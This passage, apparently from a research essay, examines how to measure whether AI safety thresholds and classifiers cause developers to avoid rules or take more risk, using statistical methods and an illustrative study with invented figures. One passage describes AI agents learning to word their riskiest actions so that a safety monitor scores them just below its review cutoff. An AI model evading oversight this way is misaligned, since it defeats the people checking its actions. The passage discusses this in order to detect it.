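Only nine models used between one and two times the EU's compute cutoff, and only Claude Opus 4 is in that range for California's. Epoch AI estimates that Opus 4 took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations to train, so it may be below California's cutoff.

There must be more models by now, but the newer figures are forecasts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 77 models above the EU's cutoff and 24 above California's by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 above California's, with scenarios from 10 to 80. Many of these models will be too far above the cutoff to be useful in a study.

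Leading developers don't stay near a cutoff for long. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it doubles in about five months, so it goes from half the cutoff to twice the cutoff in about ten months. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4, used about 50 times as much computation as the EU's cutoff. Models near that cutoff today probably come from companies behind the leaders, or are the leaders' smaller products, so we can learn little from their testing about decisions on the most dangerous models.

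Even if a researcher found nine models on each side of the cutoff, the estimate would be too rough to detect the 4-day effect in the earlier example. If testing periods typically vary by about 6 days, the margin of error on the difference between the two sides would also be about 6 days.

Neither of Epoch AI's two analyses tests for bunching, and the list of 33 can't be used for such a test because it leaves out models known to be just below the line. Small numbers would also be a problem. If 18 models were equally likely to land on either side of the line, chance alone would put 13 or more of them below it about 5% of the time.

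A much lower EU cutoff has more models around it. The European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines providers general purpose AI models* sets 10^23 operations as one of the conditions for counting as a general-purpose model. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above that level. A researcher could try a bunching test there, but the duties are much lighter, mostly about documentation and copyright, and the models are far from the frontier.

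### Uncertain estimates and uncounted capability

Developers rarely publish how much computation they used. In Epoch AI's *AI Models* database, even an estimate labelled "Confident" can be wrong by a factor of 3, and a "Speculative" one by a factor of 30. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring computation from benchmark scores, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the EU's cutoff. The true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

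Such errors hide real effects. If a quarter of the models recorded on each side of the cutoff belong on the other, a true difference of 4 days in testing will look like 2. The errors would also spread out a cluster of models just below the cutoff, so it would not show in the estimates.

Errors can also create false clusters. The EU's cutoff of 10^25 operations is a round number, so rounding alone could make models cluster there. Inflection reported exactly 1.0 × 10^25 operations for Inflection-2, which may be rounded. The company's statements implied 8.4 × 10^24 for Inflection-2.5, but Epoch AI raised its estimate to 10^25 because the model performed better than Inflection-2.

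The Commission will have better data, but only on one side of the threshold. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of expecting that it will, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A developer whose model stays just below has nothing to report. The guidelines also note that developers allocate computation well in advance, so they can tell beforehand whether a model will meet the threshold. This lets them notify the Commission early, but it also makes it easy to plan a model that stays below the threshold.

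A developer can also make a model more capable without increasing the computation that counts toward a legal cutoff. One way is distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, though the EU's guidelines add the large model's computation to the small model's total. Neither law counts the computation a model uses to answer its users, so letting a model reason for longer makes it more capable without bringing it closer to the cutoff.

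Better training methods have a similar effect. If they halve the computation a model needs, one that would have taken 1.8 × 10^25 operations takes 9 × 10^24, and the EU's presumption no longer applies to it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies invested heavily in this kind of efficiency. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Developers want to save computation whether or not there is a law, so a model below the cutoff is not proof of avoidance. Unlike avoidance, which should produce a cluster of models just under the cutoff, efficiency should reduce the computation used for models of all sizes.

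Moving the cutoff would provide a better test. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission can change it, and that France and Germany have pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on local firms. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). If the Commission moved the cutoff to 3 × 10^25 and the pile of models near it moved too, rounding could not explain the pile.

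Another EU cutoff avoids the problem of round numbers because it falls at a different number of operations for each model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model can become legally responsible for it as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original computation. If modifications of many different models all stopped at around 30%, the companies would probably be avoiding the cutoff.

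### Avoiding a rule is different from feeling safer

Suppose a developer plans a model that would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train, and the EU's duties would cut the model's risk by 30%. To avoid the duties, the developer stops at 0.95 × 10^25, and the slightly weaker model carries 5% less risk than the planned one. The usual formula gives an offset ratio of 1 − 5 ÷ 30, or about 0.83. It would be a mistake to read this as strong risk compensation, because the developer has no new safeguard that could make it feel safer and is only avoiding the cost of complying.

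Developers would avoid a rule because it is expensive to follow, and would compensate for a safeguard because it makes their work safer, so either response could occur without the other. A regulator could reduce avoidance by making the duties increase gradually with computation, but that wouldn't stop a developer above the cutoff from trusting its new safeguards too much.

To find compensation, a researcher should check whether developers that accept the duties then release models sooner or cut tests that the law doesn't require. Avoidance can bias this comparison too. If the least careful developers stay below the cutoff, those above it will look more careful even if the law hasn't changed their behavior.

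### Pressure to keep a model below a company's threshold

Company thresholds apply to the most dangerous models, but most are written in words rather than numbers. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and no score marks a model as just below that level. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

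The people making these judgements also know what will follow from them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards would be strong enough in time. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed either of two advanced thresholds, one for weapons and one for AI research, it would have had to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky thought this could be extremely damaging to the company and would have little public benefit.

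Karnofsky added that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. He was also defending a new policy, which gave him a reason to stress the old one's faults. Still, the admission reflects poorly on his employer, and GovAI also describes the old policy as giving Anthropic an incentive not to declare that models had reached higher thresholds. This is good evidence of pressure, but not that any model was put on the wrong side of a threshold.

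If the pressure did change some judgements, regression discontinuity would give the wrong answer. Suppose ten models are close to a threshold. Five are truly below it, and the developer releases them after 30 days. The other five are truly above it and need extra safeguards, so each should take 50 days, a true difference of 20 days. But the developer is in a hurry to release two of the five above, so it declares them below the threshold and releases them after 10 days. The seven models it calls "below" now take about 24 days on average, while the three it calls "above" still take 50, so the difference appears to be 26 days. This overstates how much caution the threshold causes, because the developer has moved its most hurried releases to the other side.

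The two misclassified models are themselves evidence that the threshold changed the developer's behaviour, though through avoidance rather than compensation.

This pressure should be stronger when crossing a threshold would disrupt a developer's work more. Anthropic had safeguards ready for Claude Opus 4, so it treated an uncertain case as a crossing and applied ASL-3 as a precaution. More than nine months later, even after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky, by contrast, felt the pressure over thresholds that required safeguards he thought nobody could build in time. OpenAI's framework has a similar contrast between its High threshold and its Critical threshold, which can halt development.

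A researcher could test this by giving outside experts the evidence behind past judgements without telling them what each threshold would trigger. Suppose a company judged 10 models to be below thresholds that trigger cheap requirements, and another 10 to be below thresholds that trigger expensive ones. If the experts thought 2 models in the first group and 6 in the second had crossed their thresholds, the difference would suggest bunching, even without a numerical scale. Comparing judgements before and after Anthropic's revision would be harder, because Anthropic also replaced its threshold of automating an entry-level researcher's work with one for doubling the pace of AI progress.

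Even if developers judge honestly, they prepare for thresholds in advance, which can hide a threshold's effect. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's researchers prioritized jailbreak-resistant classifiers largely because the policy required robust protection. If a developer builds such a classifier early and adds it to models that haven't reached the threshold, models just above and just below it will have the same protection. Regression discontinuity would then find no effect, even though the classifier might not exist without the threshold.

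### A cutoff with thousands of cases

The method would work better inside a company, where an automatic cutoff can apply to thousands of small decisions. Suppose a monitor gives every action an AI agent proposes a score from 0 to 100 and sends those scoring 80 or more to a second reviewer. The engineer in charge learns that a review happened but doesn't see the score. After actions that scored 79, engineers check 20% of the agent's next actions by hand, but after actions that scored 80, they check 14%. With 2,000 independent checking decisions on each side of the cutoff, the margin of error on that difference is about 2 percentage points, so the second review has probably made the engineers less careful.

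An engineer might also take the review as a sign that the agent is dangerous and check more often. The study would measure only the net effect of reassurance and alarm, so a difference of zero could mean that the two cancelled out. Agents might also respond to the cutoff by learning to describe their riskiest actions in ways that score 79. That would leave too many actions at 79 and too few at 80, which a McCrary test could detect.

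## Working through one study with numbers

Suppose a much better misuse classifier becomes available, and a researcher wants to know whether developers that adopt it release their models sooner. The study would compare the same developers with and without the classifier over six months, and estimate how adopting it changes the number of days their leaders choose to wait between first internal deployment and public release.

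The developers in this study and all figures for their releases, waits and misuse are invented. Numbers from real research appear with their sources.

The wait starts on the day most staff can use a model and excludes any days when a government held the model back. Without the classifier, the average wait is 60 days, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a wait from the average) of 30 days.

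### The smallest effect the study could detect

Before collecting data, the researcher should work out how large an effect must be for the study to detect it reliably. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide for people who run social experiments, explains the standard method. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result if the effect is real.

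Start with 30 releases, 15 with the classifier and 15 without. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the difference between the two averages, is

30 × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 11 days

By the usual 5% standard, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, the estimate would fall below the threshold half the time. For the estimate to reach the threshold 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. With a standard error of 11 days, the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 × 11, or about 31 days, so the classifier would have to halve the wait.

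This calculation treats every release as separate evidence, but releases from one company have a lot in common. Suppose five developers supply six releases each, and each developer uses the classifier for all of its models or none. Suppose also that waits at the same developer have a correlation of 0.3, which means that 30% of the variation comes from lasting differences between companies. The researcher then has to apply a correction called the design effect:

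design effect = 1 + (releases per developer − 1) × correlation = 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5

The 30 releases contain as much information as 12 independent ones (30 ÷ 2.5). The standard error grows by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.58, so the smallest detectable effect rises from 31 days to about 49.

Nobody has measured this correlation for AI developers. Jakiela's *Clustering* lists correlations from studies of places such as villages and classrooms, ranging from 0.01 for newborn deaths in Malawi to 0.62 for maths scores in Busia, Kenya. The smallest detectable effect would be 31 days with a correlation of 0.01 and 62 days with a correlation of 0.62.

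More releases from the same companies would help surprisingly little, as the table shows for a correlation of 0.3.

| Developers | Releases from each | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 49 days |
| 5 | 12 | 45 days |
| 5 | No limit | 41 days |
| 10 | 3 | 39 days |

Even these figures are optimistic, because the multiplier of 2.8 is only right for large samples. J-PAL uses Student's t-distribution, which allows for how hard it is to judge normal variation from a few cases. With five developers, the multiplier is about 4.2 and the smallest detectable effect is more than 70 days, which is longer than the average wait.

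### The results from six developers

Suppose the researcher finds a sixth developer, so three adopt the classifier and three don't. Each developer releases a model every two months. The table shows each developer's average wait over its last three releases before the adoption date and over its first three afterwards.

| Developer | Adopted the classifier | Days before | Days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
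| A | Yes | 75 | 37 | −38 |
| B | Yes | 60 | 30 | −30 |
| C | Yes | 45 | 29 | −16 |
| D | No | 90 | 71 | −19 |
| E | No | 60 | 48 | −12 |
| F | No | 30 | 25 | −5 |

The adopters' average wait fell by 28 days, from 60 to 32, but that overstates the classifier's effect. All six developers were getting faster by two days a month for unrelated reasons, which adds up to 12 days over the six months between the two averages. The wait at the other developers fell by the same 12 days. Difference-in-differences subtracts their drop from the adopters' drop, which leaves a cut of 16 days from the classifier.

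However, an average of only three releases is imprecise. Waits within one company have a standard deviation of about 25 days, so the change between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 20.5 days. The difference in average change between two groups of three companies then has a standard error of 16.7 days, and the smallest detectable effect is about 47 days even with the optimistic multiplier.

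### Why models six months apart are hard to compare

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate, it grows about 3.2-fold in six months and tenfold in a year. Comparing a developer's releases before and after it adopts a safety measure therefore also means comparing models with very different capabilities.

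More capable models could need longer testing, or they could shorten the wait by doing much of the testing themselves. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI itself probably caused most of the increase. If AI speeds up research that much, it may well speed up safety testing too.

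The trend may also differ between the two groups. Suppose the adopters had automated more of their testing, and their waits were already shrinking by four days a month. Then 24 of the 28 days would have disappeared without the classifier, and its effect would be 4 days instead of 16.

The researcher could try to adjust for each model's time horizon, but the data have gaps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* leaves out some major releases, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. Equal growth in the time horizon also doesn't mean equal growth in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

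Errors in timing the human experts matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all models equally would not distort a comparison between them.

Sudden jumps in capability are harder to adjust for than steady trends. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart of Anthropic's models in *dprkay's Shortform*. A jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fit the data quite well. If a developer introduced the classifier together with a new family of models like Mythos, the researcher could not separate the classifier's effect from that of the jump.

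New rules could also shorten the wait before release. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that developers should not use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Delaying a model's release would then delay the next model, so developers would have a strong reason to release quickly with or without a new classifier.

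### Could the 16 days be due to chance?

Standard significance tests give too many false alarms when only a few companies adopt a measure. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a measure that had no effect, with three adopters and 100 non-adopters. A test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one 22% of the time, and 84% of the time with a single adopter. The test has to estimate how much adopters normally vary, and it can't do this well from three adopters or at all from one, even with more non-adopters.

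Randomisation inference is an alternative that works in four steps:

1. Assume the classifier had no effect, so that each developer's wait would have changed by the same amount either way.
2. Pretend that a different three developers were the adopters, and recalculate the difference between the groups.
3. Repeat this for all 20 possible choices of three developers.
4. Count how many of the 20 choices give a cut at least as large as the real one. Their share is the p-value.

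The real adopters, A, B and C, give a cut of 16 days. Choosing A, B and D would give 18, and every other choice gives less than 16. Two of the 20 choices, including the real one, therefore give a cut of at least 16 days, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

If C had cut its wait by 20 days instead of 16, the real adopters would have ranked first and the p-value would have been 1/20, or 0.05, the lowest this test can give. Even if A, B and C had all eliminated their waits, this one-sided test, which counts only cuts, would still give 0.05. A two-sided test, which also counts increases, would give 0.10.

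With more developers, the p-value could be much lower. *Randomization-based Inference for Bernoulli-Trial Experiments and Implications for Observational Studies* (2017) has an example with ten units, six of them treated, which allows 210 ways to choose the treated units. Different adoption dates would also allow a lower p-value. If three of the six developers adopted the classifier on three different dates, there would be 120 possible arrangements (6 × 5 × 4), and the lowest possible p-value would be under 0.01.

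That gain applies to the average effect, not to the effect on each company. When two of eight states adopt a policy on different dates, *Which Policy Works, and Where?* (2026) counts 56 arrangements for an average effect but only 7 for the effect on one state in the early period. With so few arrangements, the paper uses a smoothed p-value because the ordinary one depends only on rank.

*Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (Hagemann, 2018) develops a related test that performs well with as few as three treated and three untreated groups. But the test is meant for large groups, so it would suit data on companies with thousands of approval decisions each better than data on companies with three releases each.

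Randomisation inference prevents false alarms only if every group of three developers was equally likely to be the one that adopted. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) warns that the comparison fails when treated groups differ systematically from the others. For example, the companies in the greatest hurry might adopt the classifier to get their releases approved, but their waits might have fallen fastest even without it.

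### Building a comparison for one developer

When no single rival is a good match for an adopter, synthetic control combines several rivals into one comparison. The table shows the last three waits before the adoption date and the average wait afterwards.

| | Three waits before, in days | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Developer D | 100, 90, 80 | 71 |
| Developer E | 70, 60, 50 | 48 |
| Half of D plus half of E | 85, 75, 65 | 59.5 |
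| Developer A | 85, 75, 65 | 37 |

D was slower than A and E was faster, but their average matched A exactly. If A would have continued to match that average without the classifier, the classifier cut A's wait by 22.5 days (59.5 − 37).

In practice a computer chooses the weights, which usually can't be negative and must add up to 1. This keeps the combination within the range of the companies it combines, so the method can't closely match a developer that was faster than all its rivals. Three earlier waits are also too few, because a combination can easily match three numbers by luck. Alvarez and colleagues explain that methods for a single treated unit typically need either many untreated units or many earlier periods, and frontier AI has neither.

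To test the result, the researcher would pretend that each non-adopter in turn had adopted the classifier and check whether the method finds a gap as large as A's. With only three non-adopters, A's gap can at best rank first out of four, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.25. Synthetic control can give A a fairer comparison, but it can't make up for having so few companies. The comparison would also be wrong if D and E had hurried to keep up with A.

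### What a shorter wait would mean

If the 16-day cut is real, the adopters may have done the same safety work faster, their frameworks may have allowed releases that would otherwise have had to wait, or they may have taken more risk. The wait is the same length in all three cases, so the researcher needs a second outcome to distinguish them, just as Anderson and colleagues counted deaths among people outside cars.

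The best measure here is the residual misuse rate, the number of harmful answers per million conversations that get past the safeguards. Suppose the rate is 10 for non-adopters. The classifier blocks 60% of harmful answers, so the adopters' rate should be 4 if nothing else changes. Adopters' frameworks allow a rate of up to 5.

| Explanation | Planned safety checks completed | Harmful answers per million conversations |
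|---|---|---|
| Faster work | 40 of 40 | 4 |
| Permitted release | 40 of 40 | 5 |
| Greater risk | 28 of 40 | 7 |

In the middle row, the model would give 12.5 harmful answers per million without the classifier, so the developer's framework would have ruled out releasing it. In the bottom row, the developer skipped 12 checks that would have found ways around the classifier. The rate fell by 3 instead of the expected 6, so the offset ratio is 0.5.

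The researcher needs a large sample to tell these cases apart. If the true rate is 4 harmful answers per million conversations, a sample of one million would still contain 7 or more about 11% of the time. In a sample of ten million, the researcher would expect 40 harmful answers at the lower rate and 70 at the higher one, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

### When some of the data are missing

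Developers may refuse to share their misuse rates. The adopters made nine releases after the adoption date. Suppose they report rates averaging 5 for six of these releases and withhold the other three. No rate can be below 0, and red-teaming suggests that no model's rate could exceed 20.

The average for all nine releases is then between (6 × 5 + 3 × 0) ÷ 9, or 3.3, and (6 × 5 + 3 × 20) ÷ 9, or 10. The non-adopters' rate is 10, so the reduction is between 6.7 and 0. The direct effect is 6, so the offset ratio is between −0.1 and 1. The researcher can't rule out either no compensation or complete compensation.

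Suppose a regulator obtains two of the three missing rates, and both are 5. The average must then be between 4.4 and 6.7, and the offset ratio between about 0.1 and 0.4, which would rule out both extremes.

If the developers shared no rates, the offset ratio could be anywhere from −0.7 to 2.7, and the study could not show whether the shorter wait had made anyone less safe.

Some models may never be released, so they have no wait to measure. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that staff at both companies worry that some models are too powerful ever to release. Leaving such models out of the average could reverse the result. Suppose that without the classifier, eight of ten models come out after 50 days and two never come out. With it, the same eight come out after 40 days and the other two after 110. The average wait for released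 models rises from 50 days to 54, even though the eight models released in both cases come out 10 days sooner with the classifier.

If the classifier never prevents a release, the researcher can calculate bounds by removing two of the ten waits with the classifier, to match the eight without it. Removing the two longest gives an average of 40 days, and removing the two shortest gives 57.5. The average without the classifier is 50 days, so the effect is between a 10-day cut and a 7.5-day increase. The researcher can also compare medians, counting a model that is never released as having the longest wait. The median falls from 50 days to 40, which is the right answer here.

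### The verdict

The researcher should report that the adopters cut their waits by 16 days more than their rivals did, but that the difference could easily be due to chance. It would be wrong to report that the classifier had no effect on waits, because this study could not reliably detect an effect smaller than 47 days. *Power calculation for causal inference in social science* calls a conclusion of no effect unacceptable when the sample is too small to detect a meaningful difference.

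The regulator could draw a firmer conclusion from the misuse data if it obtained the two missing records. The adopters' releases had a lower misuse rate than their rivals', even though the adopters may have given up between a tenth and two-fifths of the classifier's benefit. That range assumes the adopters' rate would also have been 10 without the classifier.

### A protocol for the study

Before seeing any data, the researcher should publish which outcomes they will measure and how they will analyze them. Helfrich notes in *Pre-Analysis Plans and RCT Design* that every major funder of development research now expects such a plan. In the six-developer study, the p-value depends on whether cuts are measured in days or percentages. In days, C's cut of 16 was smaller than D's cut of 19, and the p-value was 0.10. In percentages, C's cut was 36% and D's was 21%, so the three adopters have the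 three largest cuts and the p-value falls to 0.05. A researcher who chose the unit after seeing both results could pick the more impressive one.

The plan should include outcomes that the classifier should not affect, such as the wait for a speech transcription model that can't answer dangerous questions. If the adopters' transcription models also came out 10 days sooner than their rivals', a general hurry at those companies probably explains much of the 16-day cut. The researcher should also repeat the analysis with a false adoption date a year before the real one, when there should be no effect.

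Some confounders will remain unmeasured, so the researcher should calculate how strong one would have to be to explain the result. Suppose companies hurry their releases before a stock market listing. The false effect equals the number of days an upcoming listing takes off a wait, multiplied by how many percentage points more common upcoming listings are among adopters' releases than among other releases. The table shows how much of the 16-day cut would remain after subtracting this false effect.

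| Days the confounder takes off a wait | 20 points more common among adopters | 40 points more common | 80 points more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| 40 | 8 | 0 | −16 |

In the bottom right cell, the classifier would have lengthened the wait by 16 days. To judge which cells are realistic, the researcher can look at a factor the study measured, such as a rival's launch in the same month. If a rival's launch shortens the wait by 10 days and is 20 percentage points more common among adopters, an unmeasured factor would have to be several times as strong to explain the whole reduction in the wait.

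The study would need these records:

| Record | Who could provide it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Dates when a small team, most staff and the public could first use each model | Developer | Measuring the wait |
| All models the company considered releasing, including those it never released | Developer | Avoiding a sample of released models only |
| Date the classifier started working in each product, and the share of harmful answers it blocked in tests | Developer | Estimating the direct effect |
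| Safety checks planned for each model, with the date staff completed or dropped each one | Developer | Telling faster work from skipped work |
| Harmful answers in a random sample of conversations, and the total number of conversations | Developer or regulator | Measuring residual misuse |
| The framework's limit, and the risk estimate that leaders saw before release | Developer | Identifying permitted releases |
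| Scores on one fixed set of tasks for every model | Outside evaluator | Adjusting for capability |
| Government orders, launch deadlines and computing shortages that changed a release date | Developer and regulator | Finding confounders |

To avoid the gap that Maheshri and Winston found in crash data, the records should include meetings where leaders considered a release and decided to wait.

Most of these records are private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal evaluations and monitoring. Outsiders can sometimes get access, as METR did at Anthropic. METR published its redacted assessment with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A researcher and the developers could agree on such a table before the study starts.

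With so few companies, even averages can reveal confidential data. If the researcher published the adopters' average wait, developer A could use its own figure to work out the average for B and C. A regulator could instead keep the company records and publish only the difference between the two groups, the p-value and the bounds.
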